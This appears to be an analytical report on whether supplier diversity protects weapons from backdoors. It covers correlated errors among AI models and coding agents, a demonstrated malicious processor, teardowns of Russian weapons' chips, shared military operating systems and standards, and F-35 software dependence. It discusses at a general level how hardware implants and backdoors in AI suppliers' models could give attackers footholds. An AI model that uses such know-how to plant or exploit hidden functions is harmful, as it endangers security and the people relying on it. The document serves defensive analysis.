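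Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the test, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, with 84.3 percent of questions right compared with 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them.

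How often models fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 frontier models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, but a measurable share of such failures in open-ended mathematics and programming. For some science questions, whether every model failed depended only on whether the models had to choose an answer or write one. The study also found that correlations between pairs of models understated the rate at which all of them failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A buyer who checked suppliers two at a time could therefore miss much of the risk that all their products would fail together.

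Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models whose internal workings can be inspected. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Two models can both be wrong simply because each is often wrong, so choosing a more accurate supplier may help more than choosing an unrelated one.

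### Repeating the 1986 experiment with AI programmers

AI-written programs have similar problems. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. They combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. When tested on a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115 inputs.

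Most of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not reliably remove the mistake. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

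Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. About two thirds of the groups never failed, while the rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, slightly more than the average single program. Diversity removed the errors completely when the three programs had different faults and did little when two had the same fault. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing the best supplier would have worked better here than mixing suppliers. But the experiment covers one small problem whose specification has been public for decades, and the models may have seen it in training.

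Different AI models also seem to introduce similar security flaws into the code they write. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation programs and found largely the same types of vulnerability in the results. Only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found similar overlap and considers insecure examples in the training data the most plausible source. If contractors for different platforms all rely on AI models to write their code, the platforms could acquire similar weaknesses even if no contractor copied from another. An attacker would still have to find the weakness in each program, since an exploit for one may not work on another with the same type of flaw.

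An armed force should probably have a second AI supplier in case the first withdraws its service or turns out to be compromised. A backdoor planted in one company's model need not be present in another's, and none of these experiments tested planted backdoors. They do show that agreement between two suppliers' models is weak evidence that both are right. This would be a problem for an armed force that used one model to check another's code for hidden functions.

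### A processor built to support later attacks

The experiments described so far concern unintentional flaws. In 2008, Samuel King and colleagues at the University of Illinois demonstrated a deliberate flaw in *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware*. Earlier research had mostly considered hidden circuits that do one fixed thing, such as leaking a secret or making a chip fail. King and colleagues instead added a small general-purpose mechanism to a processor design, which gave an attacker's software powers outside the operating system's control. They ran the altered processor on an FPGA with Linux and used the mechanism for three attacks, including one that stole passwords and one that gave an outsider complete access to the machine. The complete-access version needed fewer than 1,400 extra logic gates, a tiny fraction of the processor, and the same gates could serve other attacks.

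This weakens the claim that every platform needs its own implant. If the same processor is in twenty platforms, an attacker can corrupt it once and decide later what to do with each platform. In the earlier cost equation, the hidden circuit is part of the fixed cost *F*.

A general-purpose foothold also weakens the trade-off between reach and precision that the Defense Science Board described. An attacker who can send instructions later doesn't have to predict during manufacture whether a chip will end up in a weapon. The attacker only needs to learn where the chips went, perhaps from a public request for spare parts, and have some way to communicate with them.

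An attacker who wants to capture platforms still needs a separate payload for each one. King and colleagues could steal passwords because they knew how the software on their test machine handled them. An attacker with complete control of a missile's processor would still need to know which number in its memory to change, and what the guidance software would do afterwards. Getting that knowledge is part of *v*, the cost of each additional platform. It could be small for two missiles with related software and very large for a missile and a submarine. Denial would require much less of this knowledge, because overwriting memory at random would probably crash most computers. A shared malicious processor is therefore a much more immediate threat to the availability of an arsenal than to control over it.

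The demonstration leaves out most of what would make such an attack difficult in practice. Of the Defense Science Board's four stages, it covers only the design of the implant and the final effect, the latter on a machine the researchers controlled. Because they owned the processor design, they did not have to corrupt a supplier or get the change past the engineers who check a commercial chip before production. They also chose the software and could send the machine whatever they liked. A fielded weapon may spend years in storage with no connection to anything, and its radio may accept only encrypted messages from its own side. Laboratory work cannot show how many weapons are isolated in this way, whether their acceptance tests would catch an altered chip, or how many platforms contain the same processor.

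## Teardowns and supply records of the chips inside weapons

Investigators can take weapons apart to check whether different platforms use different parts. Most of the public evidence comes from Russian weapons, because Ukraine has recovered so many since the invasion of February 2022 and publishes what it finds in the hope of stopping the trade in components. Because the data are meant to support sanctions, they mostly cover who made each chip and who shipped it. For backdoors, it matters more whether the same chip does the same job in several weapons.

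People who say that two weapons "share" chips may mean any of the following:

- *The same vendor.* Both weapons contain chips from one company, but these may be completely different products. An attacker inside the company would probably have to corrupt two products to get into both weapons.
- *The same part.* Both contain the same model of chip or circuit board, so one corrupted product could be in both.
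- *The same role.* The shared part also does the same job in both, such as calculating position from satellite signals. An attacker who wants control needs a part in the right role, and some of the work on one payload may then carry over to the next.

The earlier toy example of a chip vendor showed how far a company's presence in an arsenal can exceed its control.

### Twenty-seven Russian systems

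In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the most detailed early study, *Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues. It relied on technical inspections of 27 weapons and other military systems, some of them damaged, that Ukrainian forces had captured or Russia had fired at Ukraine. They ranged from cruise missiles to air defences. Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank* (2022) reports that the systems contained more than 450 foreign-made components, about two thirds of them from US companies. Almost one in four of the Western parts came from two firms, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices.

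A 9M727 cruise missile and a Kh-101 cruise missile each contained 31 foreign components, though not necessarily the same ones. Their vendors overlap, but mergers make the overlap hard to judge. The 9M727 had parts from the US chipmaker AMD, and the Kh-101 had parts from Xilinx, which AMD now owns. Grouping vendors by current owner would combine the two, although they were almost certainly separate companies when they made the chips.

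Many of the parts cost only a few dollars and are also used in household goods such as microwaves. They therefore came through the global commercial supply chain, which the Defense Science Board considers easy for an attacker to enter but hard to use against a particular weapon. In principle, the buyers of more than 80 of the chips were easier to identify, since exporters had needed a US licence to ship those chips to Russia since 2014 or earlier.

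### One circuit board in a missile and a helicopter

The strongest public evidence that different weapons share parts comes from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones. *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) compares equipment that its investigators had examined in Ukraine up to July 2022. They found that the cruise missiles' satellite-navigation systems all used the same non-Russian components, and that the on-board computers of a Kh-101 cruise missile and a Ka-52 attack helicopter contained identical boards.

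The shared boards would be hard to guess from the outside, because a missile and a helicopter have different shapes, crews and tasks. A hidden function in the boards would give an attacker the same way into both, but the boards probably run different software, so the attacker would still need separate malicious code for each. By contrast, if several missiles calculate their position with the same unit, the unit does the same job in each, and what an attacker learned about one missile's navigation would presumably help with the others.

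Later data from the same organisation help explain this overlap. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) describes a satellite-navigation unit that investigators found in four models of Russian missile. A Russian company makes the unit, mostly with imported electronics, so every missile that has it contains the same set of chips, which may come from many vendors. Another Russian company's oscillators, which keep time for other circuits, turned up in several ballistic missiles, a cruise missile and drones. When a domestic company builds foreign chips into one product and sells it for several weapons, lists of foreign components can easily miss that the weapons share that product.

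### Nearly 6,000 foreign components

Ukraine's military intelligence agency runs a public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons. Its totals come from the agency's own page on War & Sanctions, *Components in the aggressor's weapon* (2025), from reports by dev.ua and DroneXL (2026), and from ArmyInform's *Foreign Technology Is Killing Ukrainians* (2026).

| Date | Components | Weapon systems | Components per system |
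|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4,672 | 164 | 28.5 |
| June 2025 | 4,876 | 170 | 28.7 |
| March 2026 | 5,534 | 190 | 29.1 |
| August 2026 | 5,816 | 202 | 28.8 |

The last column hardly changes. If the database listed each type of component only once and weapons shared many parts, each new weapon should add fewer new types than the one before. Either Russian weapons share very few parts, which is hard to reconcile with the identical boards and navigation units, or the database lists a shared part again under each weapon. The second explanation seems likelier, although UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, calls the entries distinct components. Investigators may also keep adding parts to weapons already in the database, which would hide a decline. In any case, the total does not measure diversity. The same outlet has reported 100,000 Western parts in the missiles and drones used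 in strikes in one October, but that figure counts individual pieces and is an even poorer guide to the number of designs.

The national shares in these datasets also vary widely. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) attributes 72 percent of 2,797 foreign components to US companies and 4 percent to Chinese ones. In the data Hayes reports, only a third of the components in Russian missiles and drones carry the mark of a US-owned company. Part of the difference arises because the lower figure is a share of all components, including Russian parts and parts whose maker the investigators could not identify. About a third of the components in the sampled missiles were Russian, compared with 7 percent in the drones.

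KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (2026) uses trade records to follow "common high-priority" goods, the products that sanctioning countries most want to keep out of Russian weapons. China now accounts for about 75 percent of reported exports of these goods to Russia, and direct exports from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared. Trade figures show the route a chip took rather than its brand, which is marked on the chip, so three quarters of the chips are not necessarily Chinese products. For example, an American company may have designed a chip that a factory in Taiwan made and a dealer in Hong Kong sold on.

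A part's supply route matters for backdoors because each company that handles the part has a chance to replace or alter it. Conflict Armament Research traced hundreds of supply chains for components from different manufacturers, and according to Hayes many of them led to a few large distributors. An arsenal with chips from 300 makers could therefore depend on far fewer distributors. A distributor is much less able than a designer to add a sophisticated hidden function, but it can substitute one part for another.

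### American chips in Chinese flight computers

Recent drones show that a count of brands can be misleading. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics in Russia's Geran-2 attack drone by May 2026. But most of the foreign components identified in two newer, jet-powered drones were American: 76 of 98 in a Geran-4 that Ukraine shot down in August 2026, and 81 of 115 in a Geran-5 from September. The Geran-4 had 10 Chinese components and the Geran-5 had 11.

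By this count, Chinese companies supply about a tenth of the foreign parts in the newer drones. But Chinese manufacturers also built the flight computers for both models, specifically for the Russian factory that assembles the drones, and put the Western chips inside. Both models also use the same Chinese modem to carry video and control commands. The share of chips therefore greatly understates the position of the Chinese suppliers, as it did for the specialist vendor in the toy example. There is no evidence of a backdoor in any of these parts, and a supplier that builds a flight computer to a customer's order may know little about the software the customer later installs.

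Other teardowns support the point that a chip's function matters more than its country of origin. dev.ua reports that two of 15 components in a Russian anti-jamming antenna came from US companies and most of the others from China. The main chip, which determines which incoming signals to ignore, came from a Chinese institute. DroneXL notes that German transistors are in every version of the Geran, but a transistor is a simple switch, and it is hard to see how anyone could steer a drone with one. A batch that failed early could still ground many drones.

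Different types of weapon also use the same advanced computing parts. DroneXL mentions a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer from the US company Nvidia, in an upgraded attack drone, and ArmyInform mentions another in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, more than half of the AI-enabling components found in Russian unmanned systems came from companies headquartered in the United States. If more weapons use the same few commercial computers for image recognition, the most capable component in each weapon could also become one of the most widely shared.

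Drones from opposing armies can have the same suppliers. Bellini (2026) reports in *Chinese dual-use electronics are helping Iran and Russia build deadlier drones* that Chinese electronics and engines are ending up in Iranian and Russian drone and missile programmes. Ukraine also relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. Fulco reports in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that it has since reduced this dependence drastically but still needs some Chinese parts that are hard to replace at the same scale and cost. Part of the difficulty, according to Tollast (2025) in *Drones*, is that China dominates the production of sensors, permanent magnets for motors, and mature semiconductors, the older types of chip that most drones use.

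This overlap is a problem for attackers as well as buyers. If a hidden function in a common drone part could only make every unit fail, using it would also stop the drones of the attacker's friends. The attacker would need a way to tell the units apart, which is the targetability that the NSA guidance grades. A supplier can more easily favour one side by refusing to sell to the other, and Tollast describes China tightening export controls towards Ukraine while the flow of parts to Russia grows.

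### Two copies of the same weapon

Units of a single platform can also differ. Hayes cites a Kh-69 cruise missile, examined by investigators in August 2024, in which 29 percent of the components dating from 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those from 2023. A missile from an earlier production run would presumably have had a very different mix. UNITED24 Media quotes a similar comparison for the Iskander missile, whose 2025 version had fewer American and European parts than the 2022 version and more from Russia and Belarus. A forensic comparison of the Geran-2 that UNITED24 Media published found that Chinese parts had replaced only some less important ones between 2025 and 2026.

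An attacker who corrupted one product in 2021 would therefore reach some units of a platform and miss others, so the share of platforms reached can be much higher than the share of units. Sanctions have probably made the parts in Russian weapons change unusually often, though, because factories have had to use whatever they could get. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, complained that the electronics in American weapons stay the same for too long.

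The main Russian datasets differ in the closest kind of overlap they show:

| Evidence | Closest overlap | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues, totals for 27 systems | Same vendor | The totals do not link parts to functions |
| War & Sanctions, totals for up to 202 systems | Same vendor | The totals do not show how often a part recurs |
| KSE Institute, trade records | Same shipping route | No link to a particular weapon |
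| Conflict Armament Research, navigation units and computer boards | Same part in the same or a similar role | Only a few types of weapon |
| Shumlianskyi, Geran-4 and Geran-5 | Same part in the same role, for the modem | Two related drones from one factory |

Wreckage is also a biased sample, because investigators see only what survives an explosion and what Ukrainian authorities let them examine. Missiles and drones dominate because Russia fires them at Ukraine in large numbers. Submarines, strategic bombers and command centres are absent, and their hardware may be more or less varied.

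### What is public about American weapons

No comparable public collection of parts exists for American weapons, so the evidence consists of rough totals, the claims of interested parties and a few incidents. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) estimates that US Air Force weapons use tens of thousands of types of microelectronic parts from hundreds of fabrication and packaging plants around the world. These figures imply that an average plant handles dozens of part types, and possibly hundreds, so there is less diversity among the factories than among the parts. The estimate therefore supports the case for diversity less strongly than the number of part types alone would suggest.

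The same study describes how sharing a component can undermine one programme's efforts to protect it. One Air Force programme may depend on the component for its weapon's survival and guard all information about it, while another uses the same technology in a low-risk system and does not think it worth protecting. An attacker could then learn about the component from the second programme. Classification rules make this worse because they often prevent the services from coordinating, and the two programmes may not know about each other.

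Most estimates of foreign dependence come from people with an interest in the answer. *How to end China's chokehold on the Pentagon's supply chains* (Ferrari and Rosenblatt, 2024) cites the data company Govini, which found Chinese firms in Defense Department supply chains across 12 critical technologies. Govini sells supply-chain analysis to the government, so it benefits when officials worry about supply chains. The article calls the firms "countless" and gives no number. *Peace through secure supply chains* (Navarro, 2026) estimates that the supply chains of major programmes are five or six tiers deep and says that the government often sees only the first or second. Navarro was defending a new order from the Trump administration, but the estimate fits what the GAO audit found for the F-35.

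None of these figures shows that two American weapons share a part. A Chinese firm would count as present in the supply chain whether it supplied a chip, a screw or a chemical.

The F-35 shows that one low-tier material can spread through an entire international fleet without the prime contractor noticing. In September 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s after learning that a magnet in the aircraft contained an alloy from China, which US procurement law prohibits. The magnet was in a turbomachine, a unit that helps to start the engine and provides power, which Honeywell supplied to Lockheed Martin. All of the more than 800 F-35s delivered by then had the same part. Deliveries resumed in October under a waiver because the Pentagon considered the magnet harmless, and a magnet can neither store instructions nor transmit anything. GAO's later finding of more Chinese magnets in 2023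 and 2024 suggests that the first discovery did not lead to a full search.

Counterfeit parts from one source can spread across platforms. The US Senate Armed Services Committee reported in 2012 on about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in military supply chains, involving more than a million parts. It traced about 84,000 suspect parts to a single company in Shenzhen. Some were memory chips in the cockpit displays of two transport aircraft, the C-130J and the C-27J. Others went into equipment for a surveillance drone, an armoured vehicle and a guided artillery shell, which have almost nothing in common. The parts reached the prime contractors through a series of dealers, so the contractors had presumably never heard of the company.

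The counterfeiters wanted money, and their parts, mostly old chips with new markings, contained no known backdoors. The inquiry is evidence that unapproved parts could pass buyers' checks and spread widely, but these parts went wherever dealers happened to sell them, with no sign that anyone could choose the destination. The display maker noticed the problem after the memory chip's failure rate more than tripled, a symptom that a carefully made implant would not produce.

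Counterfeits also make brand counts less reliable. In 2018, prosecutors charged a California dealer with selling old Chinese-sourced chips under the names of Xilinx, Analog Devices and Intel, according to the National Academies study. Conflict Armament Research has also confirmed with manufacturers that some of the branded chips in its sample are fakes. Two weapons with "Intel" chips might therefore have no vendor in common, and a single counterfeiter might be the source of differently branded chips in two others.

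### The July 2026 order on military supply chains

The US government has now told its own military to collect much of the missing information. On 20 July 2026, President Trump signed the order that Navarro was defending, White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026). It addresses the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, and has three main parts:

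- From 1 January 2027, the Department may waive the ban on certain metals and magnets from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea only in narrow circumstances. In most cases a contractor must first submit a plan to remove the material.
- Contractors at every tier will have to map their critical supply chains and screen their suppliers.
- Contractors that depend on suppliers under the influence of those countries will have to find and use alternatives where they exist.

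The ban behind the waivers has little to do with chips, since it covers metals and magnets and includes an exemption for electronic devices. The order only asks the Department to review how it applies that exemption. The mapping could matter much more because, as the law firm Steptoe points out, it and the search for alternative sources could extend far beyond metals and magnets. Contractors would have to submit an "indentured" bill of materials, a parts list that shows which component belongs to which assembly and traces everything, including software, to its origin. The Department would use these lists to look for bottlenecks and single points of failure.

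Such lists would come close to providing the data needed to test the diversity argument directly. With lists for fifty platforms, an analyst could count how many contain a given chip and see which assembly it belongs to in each. The assembly would often suggest whether the chip has the same role across platforms, but a parts list does not specify what a failure or a false instruction would do. The same information would be extremely useful to an attacker. The order allows the Department to share the lists with other contractors who help analyze them, so the lists' security would depend partly on those companies.

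Little of this was in force by early December 2026. The Department has until mid-January 2027 to write its guidance on mapping, and another 90 days to issue regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) advises clients that most of the broader duties on contractors take effect only through further rules, and that the order provides no new money. A separate proposal would bar circuit boards from covered nations such as China. The Department was still asking for comments on it in July (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Seeks Input on DFARS Rule for Printed Circuit Boards*).

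The order removes suppliers that a hostile government can pressure, which makes some footholds harder to get. But if many contractors replace them with the same few approved companies, each of those companies will have parts in more weapons than before. The simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this trade may be worthwhile only if the approved suppliers are much harder to corrupt.

### Factories and designs behind different chips

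Two chips with different names and makers can still have a common source. A chip company often licenses a ready-made processor design, adds its own circuits using another company's design software, and pays a factory to make the chip. Another company may package and test it. Hayes cites this division of labour as one reason a chip's brand does not reveal its country of origin.

Each of these stages is more concentrated than the market for finished chips:

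- *Manufacture.* Taiwan's TSMC had about 70 percent of the revenue of contract chip factories in mid-2025, by the estimate of the market research firm TrendForce.
- *Design software.* Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had roughly three quarters of the market in 2024, also by TrendForce's estimate.
- *Processor designs.* The British company Arm licenses the designs in nearly all smartphones and in a great many simpler devices.
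- *FPGAs.* AMD, through Xilinx, and Altera have long sold most of these configurable chips.

These shares describe the civilian market, not arsenals. TSMC earns most of its revenue from advanced chips for phones and AI, while many weapons use older chips that other factories also make. Texas Instruments, one of the two most common vendors in the RUSI study, produces most of its chips in its own plants. An arsenal's dependence on TSMC could therefore be well below 70 percent, although it might rise as more weapons carry AI computers.

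The effect of a common source also depends on whether the chips share a design or a factory. A flaw in a licensed processor design is in every chip that uses the design, so one foothold could cover many vendors' products. In the earlier cost equation, this can reduce *M*, the number of footholds, to one. A shared factory mainly reduces the number of organisations the attacker has to infiltrate, which may be the hardest part. The attacker would still have to alter each chip's design separately and get each change past the customer's tests.

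Production problems are a more immediate risk at this level than backdoors. The National Academies study describes how poor security practice once let malicious software disrupt TSMC's production and delay its chips considerably. Such a delay affects the Air Force if its weapons need the chips, even if no weapon contains anything harmful.

FPGAs are the hardest chips to classify because the weapon's designers decide their function after buying them. Dawn's report shows an Altera FPGA from the navigation system of a Russian guided rocket, and Militarnyi's *Researchers Identify 160 Companies Supplying Western Components to Russian Defense Industry* describes Xilinx FPGAs as necessary for the navigation of Geran drones. The same models could also process radar signals or control a motor. A corrupted FPGA could therefore be in many platforms without its maker knowing what it does in any of them.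 To do more than make it fail, an attacker would normally have to learn how each designer had configured it, which the chip's supply records do not show.

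## Surveys of shared operating systems, standards and AI suppliers

Two weapons with no chip in common can still run the same operating system. A hidden function in that operating system would give an attacker a way into both, however different a teardown showed their hardware to be. Armed forces also have more reason to reuse software than chips, since copying software costs almost nothing.

### One program on unlike hardware

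Programmers write most software in languages such as C, and a compiler translates it into the instructions of one type of processor. Another compiler can translate the same program for a different type. Only a thin layer of an operating system depends on the details of the circuit board. In real-time operating systems, this layer is the board support package, which starts the processor and controls the memory, clocks and ports. The vendor writes most of the rest once and sells it to makers of printers, routers and aircraft.

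ArduPilot, a free drone autopilot program that began among hobbyists, runs on dozens of different flight-control boards. 404 Media reported in June 2025 that ArduPilot guided the Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bombers on their airfields.

A backdoor in the original program survives translation, so every version would contain it. Exploits for accidental flaws are less portable. To take control of a machine, an attacker usually needs instructions that suit its processor and memory layout, whereas input that crashes a program on one processor will often crash it on another. Common software can therefore help an attacker extend one foothold to different types of hardware, but some of the cost of each additional platform in the earlier cost equation remains, especially for capture.

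Standards make reuse even easier. ARINC 653, an aviation standard, specifies how an operating system gives each application its own memory and processor time, so that a faulty display program cannot stop the flight controls. This separation would also hinder an intruder who got into the display program, but an intruder who controlled the operating system could bypass it.

### Operating systems in named weapons

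No government publishes a register of the software in its weapons. The examples below come from vendors' announcements and press reports, some of them more than fifteen years old.

| Operating system | Type | Reported military uses |
|---|---|---|
| VxWorks (Wind River) | Real-time | X-47B experimental drone, A400M transport aircraft, 767-based tanker |
| INTEGRITY-178B (Green Hills) | Real-time, for safety-critical equipment | B-1B bomber; F-16, F-22 and F-35 fighters |
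| LynxOS (Lynx) | Real-time | Small control computers on the Zumwalt destroyer |
| Linux | General-purpose | The Zumwalt's main servers; ground control for the MQ-8 Fire Scout drone |
| Windows | General-purpose | Command systems of British nuclear submarines |

The second row is the best evidence here against the claim that every platform is different. The B-1B first flew in 1984 and the F-35 in 2006, and different companies designed the B-1B and the F-16, yet all four aircraft have reportedly used one vendor's operating system. But an aircraft contains dozens of computers, and an announcement that it "uses" INTEGRITY-178B may refer to only one of them. Like the lists of chip vendors, this list mostly shows that a product is present somewhere on a platform. A single platform can also use different operating systems. The Zumwalt runs Linux on its servers and LynxOS on the small computers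 that connect them to the ship's machinery.

The National Academies chose the avionics of an enemy fighter as a hard target partly because they were unlikely to run a commercial system such as Windows. The point about Windows seems right, but INTEGRITY-178B is also a commercial product. Green Hills has also sold it for the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787 airliners, so an attacker could study it without getting hold of a fighter. The aiming and steering programs that run on it are still specific to the aircraft, so the shared system helps an attacker much more with the foothold than with the payload.

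### URGENT/11

In July 2019 the security company Armis announced URGENT/11, a set of eleven flaws in IPnet, the component of the VxWorks operating system that handles network traffic. According to The Register's _Oh sh*t's, 11_, six of the flaws could let an outsider take over a device, two could make it stop working, and three allowed leaks or tampering. VxWorks ran on an estimated two billion devices. Armis thought 200 million of them were vulnerable, but Wind River, which makes VxWorks, considered this too high and said the affected machines were mainly modems, routers and printers. Nobody had reported an attack that used the flaws.

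IPnet's original maker, Interpeak, licensed it to other vendors before Wind River bought the company in 2006. SecurityWeek's *Urgent/11 Flaws Impact More RTOS Used by Medical, Industrial Devices* lists six real-time operating systems besides VxWorks that had used it, including Green Hills's INTEGRITY. Armis confirmed the flaws in products running five of the six, such as an infusion pump, a printer and a wireless access point.

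Several vendors replied that their connection to IPnet was old or indirect. Green Hills said IPnet was a third-party add-on it had offered between 2003 and 2006, and ENEA, another of the six, had not used it since 2007. These dates are less reassuring for weapons than for office equipment, because electronics stay in weapons for so long. The US Food and Drug Administration gave a similar warning about medical devices, since some manufacturers held licences that let them keep using IPnet without support.

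A survey that counted VxWorks and INTEGRITY as two independent systems would have missed the IPnet library they shared. A single backdoor hidden in IPnet before 2006 could have provided a foothold in seven vendors' products. The number of separate footholds an attacker needs, *M* in the cost equation, can therefore be much smaller than the number of operating systems in an arsenal.

The brand name could also make devices look more alike than they were. Wind River said that its safety-certified editions, VxWorks 653 and VxWorks Cert, were unaffected. Aircraft makers use such editions where a software failure could cause a crash. Certification requires detailed evidence about the code, which gives vendors a reason to leave out whatever they can. Every ordinary version from 6.5 onwards had at least one flaw that allowed a takeover, but each flaw affected a different set of versions, so an attacker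 would have needed more than one exploit to cover them all.

Military aircraft may still have been vulnerable. The only evidence that the certified edition was unaffected is the vendor's own statement, and a weapon with that edition in its flight computer might have an ordinary one in a radio or in its maintenance equipment. Neither The Register nor SecurityWeek names an affected weapon, and an attacker would have needed network access to one. Certification is mainly meant to catch mistakes. The extra scrutiny would make a deliberate insertion harder to hide, but a corrupt vendor could try to put it in both editions.

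Repairs were slow for reasons that apply to weapons too. Wind River released corrected software on 19 July 2019, before the announcement, but each manufacturer then had to identify which of its products contained VxWorks and test the update on them. Armis warned that fixes for medical and industrial devices often need extensive testing and certification before manufacturers can send them out.

### Rules that make parts interchangeable

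IPnet spread because vendors found it convenient, but the US government also promotes common designs. Since 2019 the law has required new major weapon programmes to follow a "modular open systems approach" as far as practicable. A programme divides the weapon into modules with published interfaces, so that another company can later supply a better radio or processor without a redesign of the rest of the weapon. This is meant to stop a prime contractor from locking the government into its own parts. GAO reported in January 2025 that 14 of 20 programmes it had reviewed were using the approach to at least some extent, and recommended more coordination across programmes.

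The standards cover several layers:

- *Wiring.* MIL-STD-1553, a standard for passing data between an aircraft's computers, dates from the 1970s. It first flew on the F-16 and is now in a great many Western military aircraft.
- *Circuit boards.* The Sensor Open Systems Architecture (SOSA) specifies the size, connectors and behaviour of plug-in cards for radars, radios and similar equipment.
- *Software.* The Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE) specifies the interfaces between an aircraft's applications and the software beneath them. Versions of VxWorks, INTEGRITY and LynxOS all conform to it.

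FACE shows why a shared standard's effect on diversity is hard to predict. It doesn't impose a single operating system, and it lets buyers switch vendors more easily. But an application that runs on any conforming system can also be installed in many more aircraft. The number of available suppliers and the number of aircraft using a popular module may both grow.

An open standard can make compromising every platform easier or harder, depending on how many makers the programmes bought from before. In the earlier toy numbers, a foothold at a maker takes 50 person-years and a payload for a platform takes five. If twenty platforms each have a radio from a different maker, compromising all of them takes 1,100 person-years. If an open standard then leads the twenty programmes to buy from four makers, the total falls to 4 × 50 + 20 × 5, or 300. If all twenty had previously bought from only two makers,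 the same standard would raise the total from 200 to 300.

A published interface may also make payloads easier to write, because the attacker has to learn the message format only once. Two aircraft with MIL-STD-1553 wiring send data in the same way, but the meaning of each message depends on the equipment, so an attacker who wants to issue false commands still has to learn those meanings. Interchangeable parts help the defender recover after an attack. An armed force that discovers a compromised radio card can replace it with one from another supplier, while replacing a radio that is unique to its platform may take years.

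### The F-35's software and the "kill switch"

The United States and its allies operate more than a thousand F-35s, which share software in the air and support services on the ground. The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) tracks the condition of each aircraft, orders spare parts and supports mission planning. A successor, ODIN, is gradually replacing it. GAO found in 2016 that data from the US fleet passed through a single entry point to one main operating unit, with no backup for either, and that a failure could take the entire fleet offline. Programme officials replied that the jets could fly for about a month without a connection. Many buyers also rely on laboratories in the United States for mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars.

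In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether the United States could disable their F-35s. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German company that makes radar for the competing Eurofighter, told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumour, and that it would be much easier to ground the aircraft through the mission-planning system.

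The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that a kill switch existed and said its agreements let every operator sustain and fly the aircraft effectively. Lockheed Martin said it delivered all the infrastructure and data that customers needed. Switzerland's defence ministry also said nobody could block its jets remotely, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. But Portugal's defence minister cited doubts about American predictability when asked about buying F-35s, and the chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee publicly regretted his part in Denmark's purchase. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak" the jet's software like an iPhone's, but gave no technical details.

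Nobody has produced public evidence of a hidden switch. The denials are hard to check because in 2009 the US programme told its partners that none of them would receive the software's source code, the form that programmers can read. Hensoldt's spokesman and Lockheed Martin both had commercial interests in the answer.

The acknowledged dependence of foreign F-35 fleets on the United States matters more to the diversity argument than the rumour does. If the United States stopped sending parts, software updates and mission data, a foreign fleet would gradually become less capable. That would be open denial by a supplier and would need no backdoor. An attacker might also want to use these channels, since an update system delivers trusted files to aircraft in many countries. However, the F-35 is a single platform, so an attacker who compromised its ground software could reach many units and air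 forces but would have no direct way into a submarine or a tank.

### Command software and AI models

Command software connects platforms that may have nothing else in common. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one screen and helps staff choose targets. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025. NATO bought a version that spring, and a few months later the US Army merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

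Maven mostly used image recognition until Palantir added large language models. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and that Maven sped up the work. According to an intelligence official, image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000.

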